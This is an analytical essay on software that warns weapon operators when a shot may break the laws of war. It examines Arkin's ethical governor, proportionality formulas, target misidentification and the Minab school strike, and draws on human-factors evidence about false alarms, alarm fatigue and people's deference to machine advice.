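The second scenario has an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy itself violates no prohibition, and the mission's rules require attacks on enemy convoys. The governor therefore moves on to the search, using figures like these:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
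|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The damage values and the limits on collateral damage are both hypothetical. The limits depend on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The targets in this mission rate a 2, which permits low collateral damage but not medium or high. A rating of 5 permits even high collateral damage, with no upper limit.

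The software considers the bomb first. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which violates a prohibition, and others would damage the apartment building. The software chooses a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. No release position avoids all civilian casualties, but the limit allows a few, so the governor permits the attack.

An operator who dropped the same bomb from the same position would see no warning, because an obligation applies and no prohibition does. The strike may well be proportionate, but the operator might still want to know about the taxi. They may have seen the driver walk away, or a family get in.

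The search also stops at the first weapon that is good enough, so the algorithm never considers firing all four of the aircraft's Hellfires. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four would succeed about 59% of the time and would endanger the taxi far less than the bomb. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb's 90% chance, but the duty to take precautions calls for someone to consider the alternative.

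### Rules that are hard to write

The convoy and the cemetery are fairly easy cases because they involve buildings that stay in one place. Surrender is harder. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's algorithm treats the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This rule takes one line of code, but it is hard to tell from a video feed whether someone has surrendered, since a man lying face down may be giving up, bleeding or taking cover. Detecting a wound isn't enough either, because a wounded fighter who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

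Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are another problem. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story by Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, about a little girl in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team while herding goats and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't target her, but a machine programmed to apply the law might have. To apply a constraint in this case, the system would need to determine what she was saying into the radio, how directly it contributed to an attack, and when her participation ended.

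Programmers can hardly encode the legal test for direct participation while lawyers are still arguing about it. A civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm directly enough. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this test fails for some civilian cyber operations that use AI, because the AI breaks the causal link between the person and the harm. An aircraft's cameras would not detect these operations in any case.

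Proportionality looks more like mathematics. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write it as a ratio:

**expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p**

An attack is lawful if the ratio is no greater than p, the point at which harm becomes excessive. Suppose an attack on the funeral would kill ten fighters and thirty mourners, and each death counts as one unit. The ratio is 3, so the attack is lawful if p is 3 or more. The law doesn't specify p or how many units each death counts as. If one of the fighters is a senior commander who counts as fifty units, the ratio falls to about 0.5.

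Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders don't put numbers on harm or advantage. They suggest having people score a large set of possible outcomes, then training a model to predict the scores. That would make the formula work, but the verdict would depend on the scorers' opinions. Their formula for minimising harm picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. It would therefore pick an attack with harm 2 and advantage 10 over one with harm 1 and advantage 4, despite the first causing twice the harm. They have not tested their framework.

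It may be better for a runtime warning to show the estimate, such as "about 30 civilians within the blast radius", instead of a verdict. The operator or a superior could then weigh it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) takes a similar view of proportionality, arguing that people have to consider the software's results in the context of the situation, which usually means some form of human control.

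*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid relying on fixed rules. It proposes digital legal documents that software evaluates each time an AI system acts, using the law in force at that moment. It distinguishes clauses that a program can settle mechanically from those that require it to interpret meaning, and it treats a military mission plan as one of these documents. This could help when rules change during a deployment, but it would not make "excessive" any easier to interpret, and it still needs empirical testing.

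A language model could also judge the shot. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a benchmark for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in such models' military decisions. A language model might recognise a funeral procession that no programmer had thought to describe. But its warning would be harder to trace to a particular rule, and the two-trigger design depends on showing the operator which rule the shot would violate.

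### Seeing the wrong thing

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that software can do this kind of legal reasoning at all. Devitt summarises Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey's argument that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning that distinction, proportionality and necessity require, and don't adapt when morally relevant features of the scene change. Kwik and colleagues describe a similar objection, that the law depends on subjective judgements only humans can make in practice.

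Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor's simulated scenarios supplied the information it needed up front, so they tested how it reasons about evidence but not whether it could obtain that evidence. For example, software given "target is near a cultural landmark" as an input doesn't have to work out where the target is in relation to the landmark.

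Arkin and his co-designers call accurate target identification "a major assumption of this research", and expect that it will eventually be possible despite the fog of war. Arkin doesn't believe that an autonomous system can be perfectly ethical in battle, but he measures it against human soldiers, who also make mistakes. He and his colleagues argue that robots could do better than soldiers in one respect, because a robot doesn't need to shoot in self-defence and can be designed to prioritise civilian lives over its own survival.

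This is a reasonable reply in a debate about whether to replace soldiers with robots, but it is less helpful for a warning, which has to add something to what the operator already sees. Software that identifies targets slightly better than an average soldier could still be wrong in most cases where it disagrees with a careful operator watching the video.

Separating evidence from rules makes the software easier to check, because engineers can sometimes prove that the rule-based part works as intended. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft. Researchers verified that it chose a plan that violated an ethical principle only if every other option was worse. No such proof is available for the part that interprets the sensors. Kwik and colleagues propose testing that part statistically for each specific task.

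A single accuracy figure can be misleading. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical loitering munition that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a desert with no buses, this hardly matters. In a town with ten armoured vehicles and 200 school buses, the weapon would target about ten armoured vehicles and 20 buses, so two-thirds of its targets would be buses.

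If the software labelled a bus as an enemy vehicle with enough certainty, the governor could not detect the mistake, because the first test would succeed, no prohibition would apply, and the obligation to attack enemy vehicles might well be true. A warning is therefore least likely when the software assigns high certainty to a wrong label, which is when an operator would most need one. A second sensor or a separate recognition program might help, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

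The Lieber Institute suggests that commanders could limit the damage by launching the weapon at night, when buses are usually empty and parked at schools, and keeping it at least 500 feet from every school. This is sensible and much simpler than teaching software to recognise every kind of bus, but it depends on knowing where the schools are.

### Old maps and missing rules

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 civilians died, most of them children, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The school was on the Pentagon's lists of verified targets. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reported that a preliminary military investigation found outdated intelligence was the likely cause.

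Satellite images had shown changes at the site for years. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody saw the note, and the military's systems didn't share data, according to The Decoder. The military was also using AI to select targets at scale for the first time, and the software suggested about 1,000 on the first day. At that volume, people were unlikely to check each building's history.

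A governor that relied on the same databases as the Minab strike would have identified the school's location as a military base. It would therefore not have applied a prohibition on attacking schools or warned the operator. Minab is weak evidence about how operators would respond to a runtime legal warning, because it was a planned strike in which no such warning was given.

A rule about the age of the data might have done better. Software can apply "Warn if nobody has checked this site for two years" perfectly, without legal judgement. According to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, the American databases did contain warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed them. Such a rule would also probably cause alarm fatigue if most records in a country are old, because the warning would appear for most targets and wouldn't single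 out the school.

An accurate list can also fail to reach the people who need it, as happened in the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Some places never get onto a list because their status changes too quickly. For example, a bridge may be a lawful target while enemy supplies are crossing it and stop being one the next day. A map that shows when and why someone classified the bridge would be more useful to the operator than one that only marks it with a coloured square.

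The system misses other violations because nobody wrote a rule against them. Arkin and colleagues describe their constraints as a proof of concept that may not fully capture the requirements of the battlefield. In their design, one person formulates the rules of engagement and another translates them into a form the machine can use. The translation can go wrong even if both people are careful, as the cemetery rule shows. Arkin and colleagues note that even among human soldiers, who can ask what an order means, poorly worded or poorly communicated rules of engagement have often contributed to unnecessary deaths.

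### Warnings that an enemy sets off

If the software forbids every shot near a cultural landmark, enemy fighters who know the rule can avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries. A broader rule gives them more places to hide. People who decide whether to fire face the same problem. The cemetery scenario comes from an Associated Press story headlined "Military Declined to Bomb Group of Taliban at Funeral". But people can change their minds after several such meetings, while a software constraint applies until somebody rewrites it.

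A protected site can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks, so the software would need a way to represent that change and a reliable source for it. After the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. If a general claim like this were enough to switch off the constraint for schools, operators would lose the warning in the kind of conflict where they most need it.

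Enemies might also fake the evidence. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire on a building that is a lawful target when her data feed warns her that civilians are walking in front of the building. The enemy has taken over the feed and invented the civilians to stop her from firing. By coincidence, real civilians are also walking past.

The warning is true, and the soldier is right to hold fire, but only by luck. Devitt explains this using the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of "tracking". The soldier's belief doesn't track the facts, because she would still have believed there were civilians in the street if it had been empty. The same test applies to a runtime warning, which should disappear when the civilians leave. The operator should also be able to check the warning against a source independent of the feed, because a warning that only repeats a false feed would seem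 to confirm it.

False evidence can also prevent a warning. An enemy who wanted to provoke an atrocity could make a civilian bus look like a military vehicle to the sensors, and the operator would get no warning before the weapon fired on it.

### No violation found

A blank screen may mean either that the software checked an up-to-date map and found no protected site nearby, or that it had no map of the area. In both cases the governor lacks the statement "target is near a cultural landmark". If it treats a missing statement as false, the prohibition doesn't apply and the operator sees no warning.

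The system could distinguish a prohibition that doesn't apply from one it couldn't check by giving each statement a third value, "unknown". For a rule against firing near landmarks, the value would be true if the target is near one, false if a recent map shows that it isn't, and unknown if the map is missing or too old. The operator could then see a message such as "Cultural sites: not checked, map from 2013". This wouldn't help with rules that nobody wrote or with a bus that the software confidently misidentifies, because the software has no sign in either case that anything is missing.

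The third value would also produce many messages, because in a war zone the software will often lack much of the information it needs. Designers could show the unknowns in a permanent status display and interrupt operators only for violations the software has detected, but operators would then have to remember to check the display.

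## False alarms and alarm fatigue

Even a good legal check could produce mostly false warnings, because most of the shots that operators intend to take are presumably lawful. Suppose operators intend to take 1,000 shots, of which 20 would be unlawful (counting a breach of orders as unlawful). If the software flags 90% of the unlawful shots and 5% of the lawful ones, it gives 18 true warnings and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the warnings are correct.

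If the software flagged 20% of the lawful shots instead, operators would see 196 false warnings, and about 8% of all warnings would be right. A lower base rate has a similar effect. With two unlawful shots in the 1,000 and the original 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than 4% of the warnings would be right. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that such a low share of correct warnings is common in automated warnings, even when the detector is very sensitive.

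The real base rate would be hard to measure, because someone would have to judge whether every intended shot was legal, including those that operators decided against.

### When operators heed warnings, and when they lean on them

A warning only matters if the operator responds to it. Suppose operators hold fire after 60% of all warnings, true or false. They would stop about 11 of the 20 unlawful shots but also hold back about 29 lawful ones. If they could partly tell true warnings from false ones, and held fire after 80% of the true and 20% of the false, they would stop about 14 unlawful shots and hold back about 10 lawful ones. The 60% is also invented. Experiments with simulated shooting tasks have measured how often people reverse a decision after a machine disagrees, but a legal warning is a different kind of advice, so those rates may not apply.

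This calculation assumes that operators stay as careful as they were before they had the software, but they may not. An operator who used to look up protected sites before each shot might stop doing so once the software does it, and so attempt more unlawful shots.

Let b be the old rate of unlawful attempts and b' the new one. Without the software, operators fire every unlawful shot they attempt, so the rate of unlawful shots is b. With the software, a share s of unlawful attempts produces a warning, and operators heed a share h of those warnings. They therefore stop a share s·h of the attempts and fire the rest. Unlawful shots fall only if:

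**b'(1 − s·h) < b**

With s at 90% and h at 60%, operators still fire 46% of the unlawful shots they attempt. The gain therefore vanishes once attempts rise more than about 2.2 times, from 20 per 1,000 to about 43. The margin depends heavily on the heed rate:

| Heed rate | Share of unlawful attempts still fired | Rise in attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 times |
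| 30% | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 91% | 1.1 times |

Alarm fatigue and carelessness make each other worse. If operators have become used to dismissing warnings and heed only 10% of them, a 10% rise in unlawful attempts is enough to make the software useless or harmful.

Operators would have good reason to rely on the software. In the invented example, it gives no warning on 933 shots, and this is correct for 931 of them. An operator who treated the absence of a warning as clearance would almost never find out that doing so was a mistake.

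The share of warnings that are correct would also rise if operators became more careless. If unlawful attempts doubled to 40 per 1,000, the software would give 36 true warnings and 48 false ones, so about 43% would be right instead of 27%. A commander who judged the system by that percentage would see an improvement, even though operators were attempting more unlawful shots.

### Setting the threshold for a warning

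Software that judges a scene usually produces a degree of confidence, and someone has to decide how much confidence justifies a warning. A lower threshold catches more unlawful shots but also flags more lawful ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, describes this trade-off. Catching more unlawful shots while flagging fewer lawful ones requires a better detector or better evidence.

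The theory also shows where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that a shot is unlawful, given the evidence. Failing to warn about an unlawful shot costs M, and a false warning costs F. A warning is worth giving if p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which means:

**warn if p > F ÷ (F + M)**

If a missed unlawful shot and a false warning are equally bad, the software should warn only when p, the probability that the shot is unlawful, is above 50%. If a missed unlawful shot is ten times as bad, the software should warn whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Many of its warnings will then be false, even when it works as designed.

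The next table applies this to the example detector at three different thresholds. Its figures are based on the standard textbook assumption that the confidence scores for lawful and unlawful shots follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Lawful shots flagged | Unlawful shots flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right | Best if a miss is this many times as bad as a false warning |
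|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 15 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 5% | 90% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 29 |
| 20% | 98% | 20 | 196 | 9% | 300 |

Somebody has to choose the threshold in the last column, and it should differ between constraints. Firing on a school is far worse than firing just outside the area where the mission's orders call for attacks. With a single threshold for both, the system would either miss too many schools or send the operator too many warnings about boundaries.

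Designers of safety equipment tend to set alarm thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and says it causes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. The approach makes sense if people respond to alarms the same way however many are false. But if a false warning makes the operator less likely to heed a true one later, the loss F from a false warning is greater than it looks, and the threshold should rise.

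If operators heeded 90% of warnings under the strict threshold in the table, 60% under the middle one and 20% under the loose one, they would stop about 13, 11 and 4 unlawful shots respectively. The strict threshold prevents the most, even though the software misses more than a quarter of unlawful shots at that setting.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, found something similar with students running a simulated chemical plant. Some had an alarm with a low threshold, which was right 43% of the time, and others had one with a higher threshold, which was right 69% of the time. The students with the higher-threshold alarm overlooked fewer faults, even though their alarm failed to flag more of them, because they responded to nearly every alarm.

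Wickens and Colcombe (2007), however, concluded in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and that designs prone to misses harm performance. Their participants, student pilots, were watching for conflicts with other aircraft themselves, whereas the students in the chemical plant had only the alarm to rely on. False alarms probably do less harm when people can see for themselves that an alarm is false.

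### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In the laboratory, people adjust quickly to how often an alarm is right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the proportion of true alarms. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest of the participants responded to every alarm or to none.

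Matching is a poor strategy if operators can't tell which alarms are true. An operator who heeded a random 27% of the 67 warnings in the example would stop about five unlawful shots and 13 lawful ones. At the 20% false-alarm rate, a matching operator would heed about 8% of warnings and stop only one or two unlawful shots.

The most useful experiments for a weapon designer are in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). In them, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty containers while the students did arithmetic or other work. The alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Every group had the same detector and only the number of faulty containers changed, so the differences between groups came from the base rate.

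In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. This behaviour, often called the "cry wolf" effect, was fairly sensible here. The students lost the same number of points for ignoring a true alarm as for responding to a false one, so ignoring an alarm that was usually wrong produced the fewest mistakes. An operator who ignored legal warnings for the same reason would be wrongly treating the two mistakes as equally serious.

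The second experiment let students open an image of the container, which took about eight seconds and was always accurate. The effect almost disappeared. Even in the 10% group, nobody ignored nearly all of the alarms, and most students checked most of them. As a result, that group made the right decision on 98% of its alarms. The group whose alarms were right 90% of the time did so on only 87%, because its members often followed an alarm without looking at the image.

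Slowing the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but giving the students a third task to do at the same time had a larger effect. The 10% group then ignored most of its alarms, and the 70% group followed most of its alarms without checking. Checking was still the most common response in the 30% group, whose alarms were about as accurate as the warnings in the invented example.

The experiments also partly support the worry about silence. In the first, all the students whose "all clear" light was right at least 86% of the time relied on it almost completely. They had no other evidence, so this doesn't show that an operator with a video feed would do the same.

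*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people used an alarm or similar aid for one task while also doing another. When alarms were right more often, people checked them less and followed them without checking more. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms were right, although only three of the studies reported how often people checked.

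Schuler also summarises an older review with a similar figure. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people working alone with people using an imperfect aid. They found that an aid did more harm than good if its reliability was below about 70%.

This rule is easy to misapply to a weapon, because when violations are rare, overall reliability is almost useless for judging whether an operator should believe a warning. The software in the invented example is right on 949 shots out of 1,000, or about 95%, which is far above the 70% line. Yet nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false, and software that never warned about anything would be right 98% of the time.

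False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a warning without anyone deciding to ignore it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports driving experiments from 2026 that tested an early warning sound. In one experiment, the sound helped people find a hazard about 0.4 seconds faster, even when it was only 80% reliable. In a second, where the errors included false alarms, the sound didn't help. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

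### Hospital prescribing alerts

The closest everyday equivalent of a runtime warning is the alert a doctor sees when prescribing a drug that may harm the patient. A stored rule triggers the alert after the doctor has already decided what to do, and the doctor can usually click past it.

Doctors override many of the medication alerts their software shows them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted more than 4.4 million alerts in the records of two Saudi hospitals, of which doctors overrode 95%. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts in different health systems. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in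 clinical decision support systems*, also starts from the finding that prescribers override most of these alerts.

Many of the alerts doctors receive are not worth following, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good advice. This is why Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate.

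People who override a warning may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode about 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). These doctors kept the prescription but said they would act on the warning. A weapon operator might similarly fire after a warning, but first wait for mourners to pass or switch to a smaller missile. If the log recorded only "fired", someone reviewing it would count the warning as a failure.

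Overrides do the most damage when a doctor dismisses a correct alert along with the useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true alerts. Reviewers of 307 sampled alerts from the two Saudi hospitals found that doctors most often wrongly overrode those about drug allergies, which can cause anaphylactic shock.

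People heed some alerts much more consistently than others. In one health system, software warned doctors who prescribed common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drug. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between, so there is no sign that doctors tired of the alerts over those five years.

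Doctors accepted only 40% of the alerts if the patient had taken such a drug before. The remaining figures imply that they accepted about 96% if the patient had not. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had coped with the drug once would cope again. An operator who has fired near the same cemetery before without trouble may well reason the same way, but a change such as a funeral could make that reasoning wrong.

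Broader alerts can also have high acceptance rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports on 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, many of them about excessive single doses and severe interactions. Doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of the alerts, with the highest rate in the emergency room, so urgent work evidently doesn't always make people dismiss warnings.

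Even when doctors respond to alerts, the benefit to patients is uncertain. A review of research up to the end of 2024, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies that compared care with and without these alerts, and describes their effect on patient outcomes as unproven. Nearly all hospital research on alerts therefore concerns what doctors click. A similar study of weapon warnings would count how many warnings operators dismissed, but would not show whether the warnings reduced civilian deaths.

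### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a good place to look for the cry wolf effect, because controllers receive many false alerts and the stakes are high. Software shows the controller a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data around 495 of these alerts. They found that 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

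Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers were already watching the radar, and often saw the problem and changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found the same pattern in an earlier report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. They studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings about aircraft flying too low. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an official error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

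Allendoerfer and colleagues were more worried by their results than Wickens and colleagues were by theirs. Allendoerfer's team estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning they were either unnecessary or correct but uninformative. They warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less sensitive to the others. The agency had asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Those incidents are compatible with the 2009 result, because a rare but disastrous lapse could easily be missing from a sample of a few hundred alerts.

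A warning about the cemetery may be accurate but still a nuisance if the operator has already seen the headstones and knows that the commander has approved the attack. The arithmetic at the start of this section counts such a warning as true, so it understates how many warnings the operator would find pointless.

The American air traffic study also covered a limited range of alert accuracy, since 42% of the alerts were true even at the worst centre. In the laboratory, people ignored alarms most when only 10% or 30% were true, and a weapon's legal warnings could easily be that inaccurate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. The American study can't show how controllers would behave when so few alerts are true.

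### Which of these a weapon resembles

Fatigue seems to depend less on the number of false alarms than on whether people can check them. Air traffic controllers can check an alarm by looking at both aircraft on the radar. In research by Manzey and colleagues, students stopped ignoring alarms when they could open an image to check them, at least until they had too much else to do. If so, whether a weapon's warnings cause fatigue depends on whether the operator can check the constraint that triggered them.

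An operator can easily check a warning about mourners if the camera shows the road. A warning that a plain concrete building is a school is much harder to check, because the evidence is in a database that the operator can't see and may have good reason to distrust. The operator is then in the same position as the students who had only a red light. Yet these warnings are also the most useful, since the operator wouldn't have noticed the problem alone. There is some evidence of the same difficulty in the air traffic study. When a conflict was hard to picture, controllers depended more on the system to alert them but were less inclined to follow its alerts.

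Time pressure makes checking harder. The students' checks took 8 or 14 seconds, with no time limit once they had started. Both times are longer than the five-second minimum that ARI proposed to Congress for a human decision. An operator watching a stationary group might have several minutes, and could behave much more like a controller.

Weapon operators also often get less feedback than air traffic controllers. A controller who wrongly dismisses an alert will usually see the aircraft get too close, but an operator who dismisses a warning and fires may never learn who was in the building. If dismissing warnings never seems to cause harm, the operator may come to believe that all of them are false.

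Alarm fatigue is less of a risk for many weapon operators than for hospital staff because they don't fire very often. The software in the example warns about one intended shot in 15, so an operator who intends a shot once a fortnight would see a warning about twice a year, which is hardly enough to form a habit. At that rate, an operator would see forty warnings in a day only after intending about 600 shots. Fatigue is therefore a bigger danger for someone supervising many weapons at once, or where the software flags every possible target rather than only those the operator tries to fire on.

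An operator who sees a warning only once every six months may forget what it means or how to check it.

### Changing the warning

One remedy is to show operators how likely each warning is to be right. In the threshold table, the strict setting produces 15 true and 10 false warnings, and the middle setting adds about 3 true and 39 false ones. Designers could show the first group in red and the second in yellow. Then 60% of red warnings and about 8% of yellow warnings would be right. If operators heeded 90% of the red warnings and 20% of the yellow, they would stop about 14 unlawful shots and lose about 17 lawful ones, compared with 11 and 29 for a single type of warning heeded 60% of the time.

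Most of that improvement comes from the red warnings. The yellow warnings stop less than one extra unlawful shot but also stop about eight lawful ones, so a commander might reasonably leave out the yellow warnings.

Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared a binary alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions, and people made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages. In the later study by Zirk and colleagues, a four-stage system also beat a binary alarm with a low threshold, but a binary alarm with a higher threshold beat them both. Most people using the four-stage system ignored its lowest level of warning, which had much the same effect as raising the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe found no gain from three levels over two.

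Graded warnings also depend on accurate estimates of the software's uncertainty. If the software misclassifies a vehicle park as a cemetery with high confidence, it will show the operator a red warning, and the colour will make the mistake more persuasive.

Warnings should show severity separately from likelihood. A shot just outside the mission's boundary may be a certain but minor breach, while a blurred group of people on a road may be a funeral. If red means that the warning is probably right, the boundary breach gets a red warning and the possible funeral gets a yellow one. Using red for severity instead would give the funeral the red warning, but operators would see more false red warnings. It would be clearer to use colour for severity and put the likelihood in words, such as "possible funeral, 1 in 5". Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend something similar for air traffic, with alerts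 that become more obvious as the situation becomes more urgent.

Hospitals have had some success with showing fewer alerts. The December 2025 review describes an academic medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules. This cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained. For a weapon, the obvious warnings to remove are those that appear when nothing in the orders requires the shot.

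Override rates alone are a poor basis for choosing which warnings to cut. A hospital that relied on them might remove its allergy alerts, which doctors often override but shouldn't. Someone needs to examine a sample of overridden warnings and decide which were right. This review is even more important for hard stops, which block an action until someone else releases it, because false ones do more harm.

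Designers can also stop the same warning from repeating. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that dismissing an air traffic alert should work like the snooze button on an alarm clock, with the alert returning if the situation meets further criteria. A weapon's software could handle the cemetery warning the same way. Once the operator had read the warning and decided that the headstones didn't rule out the attack, the software would repeat it for that target only if something important changed, such as mourners arriving.

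## Whether people follow a machine's advice about shooting

Several research teams have given people advice from a machine during a simulated shooting or target-identification task, with widely varying results. In one pair of experiments, people usually abandoned their own judgement when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. In another experiment, the labels on officer cadets' screens had no measurable effect on their decisions. None of the teams tested a warning that a shot would break a rule, so the results only cover how people respond to a machine's assessment of a target, which is one part of a runtime warning.

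### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Co-author Alan Wagner also co-wrote the 2009 proposal for the two-trigger design.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. They answered, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile. This is close to the order of events in the two-trigger design.

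The robot agreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and had left the final decision to them. Participants didn't learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that letting enemies escape would also lead to civilian deaths.

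| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in person | 423 adults, online |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
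| Identifications reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted would have done better by tossing a coin.

People mostly deferred to the robot when they were unsure. Those who reversed their answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. In the first experiment, people who reversed were no more confident afterwards, so many seem to have deferred without being persuaded. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred more often.

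The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants who worked with a talking humanoid reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements, and those who worked with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box did so in 65.1%. The text-box result is relevant to runtime warnings, which would probably be a few words on a screen.

A runtime warning can only be a reason to hold fire. The closest case in these experiments is the one in which the participant thought the target was an enemy and the robot called it a civilian. The percentages in the table combine this case with its opposite, in which the robot urged an attack on people the participant had taken for civilians. But in both experiments, participants reversed "enemy" judgements more readily than "ally" judgements, so the reversal rate when the robot advised holding fire was probably higher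 than the combined percentages. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to hold fire may sway people more than bad advice to attack.

If weapon operators behaved the same way, they would heed warnings, true or false, at a rate close to the 60% in the earlier example.

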